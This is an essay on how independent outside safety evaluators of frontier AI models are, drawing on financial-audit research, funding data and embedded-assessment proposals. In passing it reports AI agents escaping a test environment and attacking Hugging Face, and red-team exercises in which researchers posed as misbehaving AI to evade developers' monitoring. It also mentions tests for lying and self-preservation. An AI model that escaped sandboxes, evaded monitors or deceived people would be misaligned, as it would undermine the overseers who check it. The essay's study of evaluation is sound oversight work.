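# Independence of evaluators in repeated safety assessments of AI models

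## Who evaluates AI models and who pays

Before a company releases a large AI model, and often again afterwards, people outside the company test it for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour. The company usually chooses these evaluators, decides what they may see and, in some cases, pays them. The same few organisations repeat this work for each new model. The question of independence is whether evaluators working on these terms can still find and publish results the company doesn't welcome, and which arrangements make that easier. Financial auditors have faced the same question for far longer, and most of the hard evidence on it comes from fields like theirs.

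A developer is the company that builds a model. An evaluator is a person or organisation outside the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices. A developer-selected evaluator is one the developer picks or admits, with or without payment. Nearly all evaluators of unreleased models are developer-selected, because only the developer can give them access. An audit is an assessment that checks a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard and reports a conclusion others can rely on. Much current testing does not meet that definition. Evaluators interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* said that no standards exist for how they work with developers or for what their reports must contain.

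### What an assessment involves

In a typical test, the evaluator gives the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyses the responses. Some tests measure what the model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network. Others look for conduct its users would not want, such as lying or taking on tasks that nobody assigned. Another kind of assessment examines the developer's safeguards instead of the model. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, describes one in its *Progress Report* (2026). A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, acting as a misbehaving AI to find out whether the company's monitoring software would notice.

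Evaluation results matter because developers act on them. A developer that learns its model is good at hacking may make it refuse hacking requests from the general public. If the developer learns that the model lies, it may disclose this or postpone the release.

Most outside evaluators test a model through the developer's API, the remote connection that customers also use. The model stays on the developer's machines, so the developer can normally watch the test. Attempts to change this include a pilot described in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. Before a release, evaluators often work with a snapshot, an early version of the model. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body,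 received a snapshot on September 22, 2025 to look for tendencies such as self-preservation, while the London firm Apollo Research used another to look for strategic deception.

Developers share documents and internal information with evaluators less often. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and learned how those companies use them in-house. An evaluator that does such work regularly accumulates a lot of confidential information about the developers it evaluates. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality, which also cover information about METR's relationships with the developers.

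Time is the resource evaluators lack most. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, wrote in its report on OpenAI's Astra model that it had agreed with OpenAI on five business days but got four, so it cut the scope of the work. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing group, told NPR that evaluators often hear of a release only 10 to 14 days ahead.

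Findings can appear in the system card, a report the developer issues alongside a new model, and in a report by the evaluator. In the system card, the developer may describe the outside tests in its own words, sometimes very briefly. For the two snapshots mentioned above, the Future of Life Institute notes that the developer wrote its own summary of the key findings, and that the evaluators could publish independently after the developer had reviewed and possibly redacted the text.

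### Why the same evaluators keep coming back

Safety assessments soon go out of date because the models they describe change, so new ones are needed. By late September 2026, METR's dated list of its work included fifteen reports on the capabilities of particular models, the earliest from March 2023. METR did twelve of them in partnership with a developer. Nine of those twelve covered an OpenAI model and five covered an Anthropic model (two covered both).

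Most of the list, but not all of it, concerns new models. Anthropic writes periodic reports on the risks its systems pose, and METR reviewed parts or all of three of them between October 2025 and May 2026. Evaluators also test safeguards, as in the monitoring exercise at Anthropic, and investigate incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR had published an investigation of the agents' behaviour by late August.

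METR argues in its progress report that assessing a whole company at regular intervals is a more promising way to catch misaligned AI than assessing one model at its public release, because developers also use agents internally. It ran a second exercise of this kind from August to October 2026. If this practice spreads, an evaluator's relationship with a developer will resemble an annual auditor's relationship with a company more than a series of separate jobs.

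### Selection, payment and access

People who call an evaluator "independent" often mean only that the developer does not pay it. But a developer may hold three powers over an evaluator: paying it, selecting it, and controlling what it can see, for how long, and how much it can publish. Different parties can hold these powers, as a few cases show.

An unpaid evaluator may still depend on the developer in other ways. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI enlisted two METR employees and a contractor to help establish what had happened. METR took no payment, CNBC (2026) reported, but OpenAI chose the investigators and controlled access to its agents' records.

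A public body can choose the evaluator while the developer still controls publication. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute picked the data company Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorised to test models on its behalf. According to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*, developers could volunteer for the tests and then choose whether to share the results with government institutes, so they could withhold bad ones.

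Evaluators may also be given access to evidence that they are not free to publish. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR (2026) wrote a private report for each of the four companies. The companies could approve or refuse the disclosure of nonpublic evidence, but they had no editorial control over the public version. This arrangement limits a developer's power but does not eliminate it, because a conclusion is easier to doubt when the evidence behind it stays private.

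METR's three reports on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen cover evaluations it ran after release with no company involvement. The developers held none of the three powers in these evaluations. The drawbacks were that METR had no access to the companies' internal information and that the models were already public.

### The present arrangements

Four kinds of organisation do most of the outside testing. The table gives one example of each.

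| Arrangement | Example | Who selects | Who pays | Access and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor-funded nonprofit | METR | Developer and METR agree on joint work; METR alone chooses which released models to test | Donors; developers give free access and tokens | Developer grants access and clears nonpublic evidence |
| Paid specialist firm | Apollo Research | Whoever commissions the work, often the developer | The commissioning party, at market rates | Developer grants access and may review the text first |
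| Consultancy | Accenture, through its AI business Faculty | Anthropic | Anthropic | Employee-like access; no common rules on reporting |
| Government institute | UK AI Security Institute | The institute, if the developer agrees | The state | Developer grants access and may review the text first |

METR has the strictest funding rules. It has accepted no funding from AI companies, and it turns away donations made by their employees or at their direction. It was previously less strict about employees, saying in an earlier fundraising post that it was open to gifts from individual lab employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts stayed below half of its funding. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded METR in 2022. Its money comes from foundations, individuals and pooled funds, with a small part from a technical assistance contract with the European AI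 Office. The UK AI Security Institute is also a donor, so the first and last rows of the table are not fully separate.

METR does accept free model access and tokens, the units of text by which developers bill for use. It describes the amount as significant and uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. An ordinary customer would pay for these, so "unpaid by developers" is accurate only for cash. METR deserves credit for disclosing this benefit and acknowledging that it gives METR a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies.

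Apollo Research asks its clients to pay a fair market price, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), because it believes a serious evaluation industry has to be paid for its work as other industries are. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, as well as grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a developer may not take part in work on that developer.

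In January 2026, after publishing those norms, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a declared public purpose. It raised seed money from investors, keeps some philanthropic support for its governance work and part of its research, and reserves board seats for directors who are allowed to put the mission ahead of other considerations. It is also building a product arm to sell tools for monitoring AI agents, initially to companies at the frontier of developing or using them. Some of those companies are, or could easily become, developers whose models Apollo evaluates. Selling products to a developer under evaluation is a newer kind of tie than the fees, grants and shares that the 2025 norms cover.

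Irregular, an Israeli firm that tests models' hacking abilities, is more clearly a commercial case. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* reports $80 million in funding, led by the venture firms Sequoia and Redpoint, and "millions in annual revenue". Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* reports that by September 2026 the firm had 50 employees, had Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as customers, and was raising money at a valuation of $1.5 billion, though the round was not final. That summer, its customers' models had reached the open internet from its test environment. When Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked whether any clients beyond the three already known had had the same problem, the firm declined to go into details, citing an ongoing investigation. It may have had good reasons, but the public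 had to wait for each developer to disclose its own incidents.

Not every specialist sells its services like this. Transluce is a nonprofit. Its head of governance also chairs an industry group, the AI Evaluator Forum.

Consultancies are the newest evaluators. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that staff of Faculty would work inside the company as evaluators. It said it would pay for their work directly because the matter was urgent, but that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. Accenture has a separate contract with a different part of Anthropic to promote business use of Anthropic's AI tools.

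Government institutes don't need fees from developers, but they have mostly relied on developers' consent. OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements with the US institute in August 2024 that gave it access to new models before and after release. Governments also have power over releases that private evaluators lack. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) cites press reports that the White House told OpenAI in June 2026 to hold back the public release of GPT-5.6, and that officials approved early customers one by one. Legal requirements to commission outside audits are also coming, including one in Illinois due to start in 2028.

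### How much money there is

Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for licensed evaluators, estimates that a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI models. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warned in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess.

In August 2026, METR announced commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months, CNBC reported, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* gives the same $71 million figure. That is about five times the 2024 total, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because commitments are promises that may take years to become income. For example, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project*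 (2024) announced about $17 million in October 2024, more than the contributions METR recorded for that entire year.

Hiring may limit evaluators more than funding does. Barnes has said that METR's difficulty was finding researchers, and its job postings offered salaries of up to $503,000. CNBC reported that it had fewer than 50 full-time staff. Developers want to hire the same people, so even an evaluator that takes nothing from developers has to compete with them on salary.

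### Independence in fact and in appearance

Independence has two parts, and an evaluator can have either without the other. Independence in fact is freedom from influence on one's judgment. Independence in appearance is the absence of ties that would make an outsider doubt that freedom.

Gray Swan, a for-profit security firm, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are among the developers that use it and that eleven recent system cards cite its work (Gray Swan, 2026). Its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, was also leading OpenAI's safety panel in November 2025, as O'Brien reported in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (2025). A reader of an OpenAI system card that cites Gray Swan could fairly question the firm's independence, but neither source describes a test result that the overlap affected.

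An evaluator can also appear independent without being so. Real examples are hard to name, because once outsiders can see the influence, the evaluator no longer appears independent. A hypothetical evaluator might accept no fee, own no shares and have no friends at the developer, but hope to work there next year and so word a worrying result more gently than her data warrant. Her disclosure forms would show no conflict of interest. Koivula and Tlaie list later jobs at the assessed company among the threats to independence, and no rule about who pays for the assessment would remove this threat.

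Most evaluators have visible ties to AI companies, but the effects of those ties are unknown. METR has disclosed that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some AI lab staff, and that some people on one of its evaluation projects had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that such ties are more or less unavoidable because anyone with the expertise to do the job will probably have met the people under assessment.

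## How repeated work can bias an evaluator

An evaluator who expects to test a developer's next model has much more reason to care how the developer takes the current report than one who does a single assessment. That expectation can affect the report through money, access, or habits of judgment that the evaluator doesn't notice. A rule that deals with money may do nothing about the other two. Economists studying financial auditors worked out the effect of money first.

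### Fear of losing the next contract

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality* and a companion paper of the same year, asked what an auditor loses when a client leaves. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, give a clear and rather critical account of her argument. She assumes that auditing a company gets cheaper with practice. Rival auditors know this, so they compete for a new client by low-balling, which means bidding less than the first year will cost them and expecting to recover the loss later. In later years the fee exceeds the cost, and the auditor earns a quasi-rent, here a profit that lasts only as long as the client stays. The client can therefore influence the auditor by threatening to leave.

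DeAngelo's better-known result, however, is that large audit firms should be more independent than small ones. An auditor usually has other clients, each with its own quasi-rents, and could lose many of them if people learned that it had bent a report to please one. Those other quasi-rents work like a bond that the auditor forfeits if it is caught cheating. A large firm has more to lose by being lenient because its bond is larger.

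Suppose a hypothetical evaluator makes a profit of $0.5 million a year from one developer and values money 10% less for each year it has to wait. Next year's profit is worth $0.45 million today, the following year's is worth $0.405 million, and the profits from all future years add up to $4.5 million. If a harsh report raises the chance of dismissal by 30 percentage points, its expected cost to the evaluator is 0.30 × $4.5 million, or $1.35 million.

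A lenient report costs nothing unless somebody exposes it. Say the chance of that is 5%, and exposure would destroy $20 million of other business. The expected cost is then $1.0 million, so leniency pays. If the other business is worth $40 million, the expected cost of leniency is $2.0 million and the harsh report is the cheaper one. In general, leniency pays when

d × V > q × B

where d is the added chance of dismissal, V the value of future work for this developer, q the chance of exposure and B the other business at stake. With these figures the two sides are equal when B is $27 million.

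Keeping the evaluator honest here would take a bond of $27 million, the value of six more developers like the first, and an AI evaluator would struggle to find six. If each of Irregular's four big customers were worth $4.5 million, any three of them would make a bond of $13.5 million, half the amount needed. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, treats the spread of an auditor's fee income across clients as key to its private incentive to do good work. Evaluators of the most advanced models can't spread their income widely unless they also find customers beyond the few developers of those models.

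The bond also depends on whether leniency drives clients away. A company drops a discredited auditor because investors no longer trust the auditor's signature. A developer that only wants a reassuring paragraph in its system card may not mind learning that an evaluator went easy on a rival, and might be more put off to learn that the evaluator was harsh. In that case, the evaluator's other business gives it a further reason to be lenient, which is the opposite of DeAngelo's result.

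But 30 points may be far too high. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, describe DeAngelo's auditor and client as a bilateral monopoly, a relationship that both sides have reasons to keep. Few organisations can test an unreleased model, and a developer that dropped a well-known evaluator right after a critical report would face awkward questions. Still, Reynolds and Francis cite evidence that companies change auditors more often after a going-concern report, in which the auditor doubts that the company will survive the coming year.

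Reynolds and Francis also point out that an accounting firm's local offices decide what to write in audit reports. At each of the five biggest American firms, the largest client made up less than 0.2% of the sales the firm audited, but the average client made up about 8% of the sales its local office audited. An evaluator with many customers could have the same problem if one team works mostly on one developer and its leader's career depends on keeping that developer happy. In Reynolds and Francis's data, however, the big firms' offices were, if anything, stricter with their larger clients, which they attribute to fear for the firm's reputation. Pressure can also come from the evaluator's own employer. Smith School of Business' *Auditors dilemma client satisfaction turns a discerning mind to mush* describes a quasi-experiment in which experienced auditors scrutinized aggressive accounting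 less closely when either the client or their own firm pressed them.

Simunic and Stein raised two relevant objections to DeAngelo's model. The first is that nobody had shown that auditing gets much cheaper with practice. This has little effect on the calculation above, which works for any profit from repeat business. The second objection is more serious. DeAngelo defines audit quality as the probability that an auditor both discovers a breach and reports it, but Simunic and Stein find the link between the bond and discovery very vague. A large bond gives an evaluator a reason to report what it has found, but it can't make up for too few days with the AI model.

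### Fear of losing access

An evaluator that takes no fee can still lose its early access to models. That access lets it publish findings that nobody else can, which helps it attract researchers and donors. The same calculation works if V is the value of that access instead of a profit.

Suppose again that a harsh report adds 30 percentage points to the chance of exclusion, and that a lenient evaluator has a 5% chance of being exposed, which would cost it $20 million in donations. The evaluator then gains from leniency if access is worth more than about $370,000 a year to it, which is less than the top salary in METR's job postings. These figures are also invented, but an organisation that exists to test unreleased models would surely value access to them more than one member of staff. Refusing developers' money therefore removes one conflict of interest but may leave a larger one, the evaluator's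 need for access.

Access is also harder to replace than income. An auditor who loses a client can make up the money with another, but an evaluator that OpenAI shuts out can't get OpenAI's unreleased models from anyone else. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, a paper on how to set up licensed evaluators, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) conclude that the developer controls the terms whether it invites an evaluator in or commissions and pays for the work.

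A developer can also pressure an evaluator without excluding it, by giving it less notice, fewer days or an older snapshot of the model. From outside, this looks the same as a busy launch schedule. SecureBio lost a day on its Astra assessment, and nothing suggests that OpenAI meant this as a penalty. But an evaluator cannot check the developer's motive, and if it suspects a penalty, it may word its next report more carefully even if the developer intended none.

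Some groups avoid most of this bias by depending less on developers. In a comment under the LessWrong post *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, someone writing for Redwood, an AI safety research group, said that Redwood didn't depend much on official relationships with developers and that losing them would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". Redwood is judging its own independence, so the claim deserves some skepticism, but the reasoning is sound. METR likewise depended less on developers when it tested DeepSeek and Qwen models after their release.

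### Familiarity and last time's conclusion

Repetition can also change how an evaluator reads evidence, even when the evaluator has nothing to lose. People who start from an earlier estimate tend to adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. An evaluator who found a developer's monitoring adequate in spring is likely to ask in summer what has changed, while a new evaluator would ask whether the monitoring is adequate. If each change is small, the returning evaluator may keep approving a system that the new one would reject.

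*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes a worse version of this, in which people defend a decision because they have already made it. In its example, an auditor lets a company keep an accounting practice that the rules barely allow. The next year the company goes slightly beyond the rules, and the auditor ignores it because objecting would mean having to explain last year's approval. In the third year the auditor accepts a plain violation and hopes the company will fix it. By the fourth, the auditor and the company are both hiding what they did. Moore and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about how Arthur Andersen came to approve the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The hypothesis is plausible, but they don't document that the steps happened in this order.

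An auditor takes four years to complete four annual rounds, but an evaluator who tests every release from a leading AI company could complete four in well under a year. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between releases at these companies at about two months. Each new model gives the evaluator a chance to start afresh with new tests, but a periodic review of the developer's safety practices offers less of a fresh start, because many practices carry over from the last review.

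The evaluator's task also matters. Moore and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more willing to approve a self-serving proposal from someone else than to make one themselves. They see this as a weakness of financial auditing, where the company writes the accounts and the auditor only assesses them. METR both runs its own tests and reviews Anthropic's risk reports. If these results also apply to AI evaluations, reviewers are more likely to go along with a developer's conclusion than testers, who have to reach the first conclusion themselves.

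An evaluator who knows the previous model well may notice a change in behaviour that others would miss, and needs less of the limited time to set up the tests. Whether these benefits outweigh the risk of bias is an empirical question, which accounting researchers have studied for decades in work on auditor tenure.

### Bias without corrupt intent

Moore and colleagues think most professionals who slant a conclusion don't know they are doing it, because the pressures build up gradually and each judgment seems justified when they make it. They call this process moral seduction. The calculations above assume instead that the evaluator knows what an honest report would contain and decides whether to write it, an assumption Moore and colleagues think is usually wrong.

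The bias works through ordinary habits of reasoning. People with a stake in a conclusion pay more attention to evidence that supports it, and they check opposing evidence harder when they can't ignore it. Suppose a model breaks into a test network. An evaluator who hopes for a reassuring result might look for a flaw in the test, such as a password left in a file. If the model fails to break in, the same evaluator might accept the failure without asking whether better instructions would have changed the result. Each check is good practice, but the bias comes from checking only the unwelcome results, and nobody would find it by reading the checks one at a time.

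Penalties deter people who know they are doing wrong, so they are less suited to bias that evaluators don't notice in themselves. Moore and colleagues add that even a person who sees the risk faces an uneven choice between disappointing people they work with every day and a small chance of disgrace later. People who must choose between a sure loss and a gamble on a larger one tend to gamble. So the evaluator with $40 million of other business might still write a soft report, even though the arithmetic favours a harsh one.

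Sincere denials prove little on this account. Gary Shamis, who chaired a committee of the American accountants' professional body, told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2000, "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being," and he may have been sincere. The commission was then looking for an email or memo that would show an auditor knowingly distorting an audit, and the industry replied that no one had found any audit compromised by consulting work. Moore and colleagues answer that people who are biased without knowing it don't write such memos.

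That answer is fair, but it makes the theory hard to test in any particular case, since honest and unconsciously biased auditors leave the same records. Researchers can distinguish them only by comparing many judgments. Moore and colleagues admit that the evidence on whether clients' power to hire and fire auditors lowers audit quality is only indirect. In the same debate, the accounting scholar Nelson argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data before changing the system. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was the greater risk, and that the industry had used arguments like Nelson's to protect itself.

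An earlier article, *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, argued that impartiality was impossible under the arrangements of the time. The psychology supports a weaker claim: there is good reason to expect some bias in evaluators who depend on developers, but the psychology can't be used to estimate how much.

Moore and colleagues suggest an approach that doesn't require changing who pays. People tend to shift toward the views of an audience whose wishes they know, but tend to examine their own reasoning more critically when they must justify it to experts whose views they can't guess. An evaluator could use an internal reviewer whose views its staff can't guess, provided that managers can't overrule the reviewer. Arthur Andersen had a group with this job, but the firm's leaders overruled the group's recommendations on Enron.

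### Jobs and shares

The hope of a job at the developer affects individual evaluators even when their organisation is secure. Moore and colleagues report that auditors at all levels often take jobs with their clients, and that staff also moved between Andersen and Enron. They object partly because an auditor who wants to join a company has a reason to please it, and partly because auditors find it harder to think of a company as an outsider would when their former colleagues work there.

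However, an evaluator's hope of being hired by a developer could bias a report in either direction. Developers employ people to find faults in their models, so a candidate may impress them most by finding a serious one. Letting the developer describe that fault gently in the system card would also show tact. An evaluator's technical results could therefore be excellent but their public wording too soft.

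Owning shares in a developer is a simpler problem, but a common one. Koivula and Tlaie note that some evaluators will come from AI companies, and that former employees usually can't sell their shares right away. Kalkar and colleagues endorse the AEF-1 rule that people step aside if they or their immediate family directly hold shares in the company being evaluated. Apollo Research has a similar rule.

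Neither rule, as stated, covers shares in a competitor. A former Anthropic employee with Anthropic shares could evaluate an OpenAI model and would gain, if only slightly, from a damaging result. This gap seems to matter in practice, because there are so few leading developers and so many evaluators used to work for one of them.

### The pull toward finding danger

Owning shares in a developer's competitors is a minor reason to want a bad result, and funding is probably a larger one. People who donate to organisations that test AI for catastrophic abilities presumably worry about such abilities. If several reports in a row find little, donors may decide that their money would do more good elsewhere. An organisation known for alarming results may also get less attention for a dull one. Companies can have a commercial interest in bad results too. For example, a finding that AI agents deceive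 their users would make Apollo Research's monitoring tools easier to sell.

There is little evidence that any of this has changed a result. Kalkar and colleagues say that evaluators shouldn't earn more for discovering more failures. They also warn that evaluators and developers' staff share social circles and similar ideas about AI risk, which could produce an ideological "monoculture". But they leave how to detect political or ideological conflicts to further research, and they don't name any evaluator who exaggerated a danger. Their warning may be right, but they have an interest of their own. They want evaluation to focus less exclusively on catastrophe and more on everyday uses of AI, and two of them organise a project that gives those uses more attention.

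An evaluator's wish to please donors probably doesn't cancel out its wish to please developers, because the two affect different parts of the work. Donors' worries are most likely to influence which dangers the evaluator looks for, while a developer's goodwill is most likely to influence how the evaluator describes that developer's conduct. An organisation could easily test only for catastrophic risks and still be too polite about the company it tested.

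Evaluators can reply that their reputation protects readers from both errors, because an evaluator that exaggerates will lose the trust of officials and developers, and one that covers for a developer will lose everyone else's. Publishing the methods makes either error easier to catch, especially when the model is public and other people can rerun the test. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators also record their questions and methods before testing begins, and report planned tests separately from later exploration. Evaluators could then no longer wait for the results before choosing which tests to count.

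This is a good reply for a test with a clear score on a released model. It is much weaker when the evidence is private, as with a developer's internal monitoring or a model snapshot that no longer exists. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate, and they are hardly better placed to judge an evaluator who endorses those claims. In the earlier example, if the chance of exposure fell from 5% to 1%, the evaluator would need $135 million in other business for honesty to pay, up from $27 million.

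Reputation also does little to prevent bias when the finding is a matter of judgment. Given the same data, one evaluator could call a risk "low" and another could say they "cannot rule it out", and there is no agreed standard to show that either is wrong. Warnings about future models pose especially little risk to an evaluator's reputation, because if nothing bad happens, the warning may have been early or the developer may have acted on it. An evaluator who doesn't know she is biased also won't think she is risking her reputation.

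## Independence by agreement with the developer

A developer and an evaluator can try to limit these pressures in a written agreement. The developer still chooses the evaluator, and may pay it, but signs terms that leave the conclusions to the evaluator. Developers, many evaluators and some academics favour this approach. Charnock, Williams and colleagues, most of whom work at the research institute GovAI, make a detailed case for it in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). They write about embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the developer, usually at its offices, with access to internal systems, staff and documents.

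### The case for going inside

A test through the API can show that a model is able to break into a network, but not whether the developer would notice its own agents doing so, which depends on monitoring software, permissions and working habits inside the company. Charnock and colleagues call such risks "difficult (or even impossible)" to judge from material a developer can safely send out, and cite the Hugging Face attack as an example of what outside testing misses. An evaluator on site can also ask staff about an odd result and change the plan to follow it up.

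Access like this puts the developer's secrets at risk. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, AI companies worry that evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to rivals. A developer that is free to refuse will therefore admit only people it trusts, and few people have the necessary skills. An evaluator that insisted on its own terms would probably be limited to the API again. Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators who already know a developer's systems from earlier assessments to respond faster after an incident, although the same familiarity can make them slower to question what they approved last time.

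Agreements also allow evaluations to happen quickly. In March 2026, one researcher spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring for METR and found weaknesses that the company hadn't known about. By mid-November OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations. Illinois's audit requirement, by comparison, doesn't start until 2028.

The comparison with other industries helps this case less than it seems to. Charnock and colleagues point out that on-site assessment is normal in nuclear power, banking and meat production, but the American rules they cite give government inspectors a right to enter. A nuclear plant doesn't pick its inspector or negotiate which staff the inspector may talk to. These precedents show that outsiders can work inside a sensitive business without ruining it, which is a fair answer to the worry about secrets, but not that inspection works when the company sets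 the terms. Charnock and colleagues seem to accept part of this, since they want the most serious unresolved concerns to go to a government body once the practice matures.

### What the September pledges left open

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Neither promise was a contract, and supporters of the idea disagreed about what a contract should contain.

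The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, had already taken a loose position. Its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) allows developers to bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". One use it describes is confirmation, in which outsiders check how the developer did its own assessment and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Letting the developer decide when outside help would be useful works better for advising the company than for assuring the public.

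Charnock and colleagues want developers to give up much of that discretion. They recommend giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, plus anything else the evaluators ask for unless the developer can give a specific reason to refuse. The evaluations would be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter and a published response from the developer.

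On 18 September, more than 100 people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed an open letter that is stricter about money. Under AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), no leading developer should own or govern an embedded evaluator or do other significant business with it. The signatories also want developers to embed several organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree. Some signatories work for METR, SecureBio or Transluce, though all signed in a personal capacity. These organisations would gain if developers embedded more nonprofits. The condition about other business is sensible, even though it would exclude some of their competitors, such as consultancies.

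OpenAI published its own preferences for safety assessments four days later. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wants assessors to examine "safety claims", which are specific assertions about a model that can be tested against evidence. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, and the right to request redactions.

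### How the main terms work

Editorial control means that the evaluator decides the conclusions and wording of its report. The developer can point out mistakes but can't rewrite the text. Without this term, the developer can summarise the findings in its own words, as developers already do in system cards. Editorial control is of little use, however, if the evaluator can't reveal what it saw.

That makes the redaction clause at least as important. Suppose an evaluator finds that a developer's monitoring missed 40 of 200 planted attacks, and that most of the missed attacks were hidden in one type of file. The developer has a good reason to redact the file type, which would help an attacker, but not the number of missed attacks. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would allow redaction only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public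 safety, and would put a time limit on the process. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators should say whether a redaction matters to their conclusions. Readers would then know whether something important was missing, though not what it was.

It is reasonable to give a developer time to fix a security hole before publication, but the evaluator should also be able to check the fix. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher into OpenAI to test its monitoring. OpenAI later told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it was using. CNA reports that the two evaluators had not verified the fixes.

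A ban on outcome-contingent payment, such as a bonus for a clean report, is easy to write and obey, but it doesn't remove evaluators' fear of losing the next contract. The letter's signatories therefore also want protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that evaluators can count on even after an unflattering report. They don't specify where that money would come from.

Unlike these bans, disclosure leaves a tie in place, but it tells readers about it and lets them decide how much to discount the report. The letter asks evaluators to mitigate conflicts as well as disclose them, presumably through steps such as keeping a conflicted person off the team.

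Cooling-off periods, which bar evaluators from certain jobs for a while after an assessment, can protect a developer's intellectual property or an evaluator's independence. Charnock and colleagues list them as a way to protect intellectual property, and a developer with that aim would want to keep evaluators from joining a competitor. To protect independence, the agreement would have to keep evaluators from joining the developer itself, and a developer that hopes to recruit them has little reason to propose that. Either restriction would make evaluation work less attractive to people whom developers already want to hire.

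Escalation terms specify whom the evaluator can contact when the developer's staff refuse access or ignore a finding. Charnock and colleagues recommend making a senior employee accountable for the response and sending unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body. The letter's signatories want "prompt and unfiltered communication" with boards. Both measures protect against a manager who hides bad news from the board, but they don't help if the board is unwilling to act on it.

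### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum has put some of these terms into its standard AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, which includes a checklist for the evaluator to fill in. METR, SecureBio and Transluce have adopted it for at least some of their work. Transluce's head of governance chairs the forum, so the standard is partly the work of the people it applies to.

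Under AEF-1, the developer must not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in it. It must also state whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. A separate rule covers staff who hold shares.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, quotes these provisions and finds many gaps in them. The employment question covers only current employment, so it misses anyone who left the developer last month or has a job offer from it. He contrasts this with the journal *PNAS*, which asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. One person on METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, and the checklist still correctly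 recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. A former OpenAI employee who had moved to METR worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, and the checklist didn't mention his earlier job.

This is a strong objection, and the forum could answer most of it by adding a time period and a question about job talks. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosures, which the standard didn't require. His examples show that a biased evaluator could pass the checklist, but not that one has, and his description of the evaluations as "clearly captured" goes further than his evidence.

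He also objects that AEF-1 has no question about donors' stakes in AI companies and can't address an evaluator's hope of future access. The forum could add a question about donors. Future access is harder, because every evaluator that wants to return has this conflict, so disclosing it wouldn't help readers tell evaluators apart. Only a promise about future access would help, such as a fixed term that the developer can't cut short after a bad report.

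### OpenAI's four agreements

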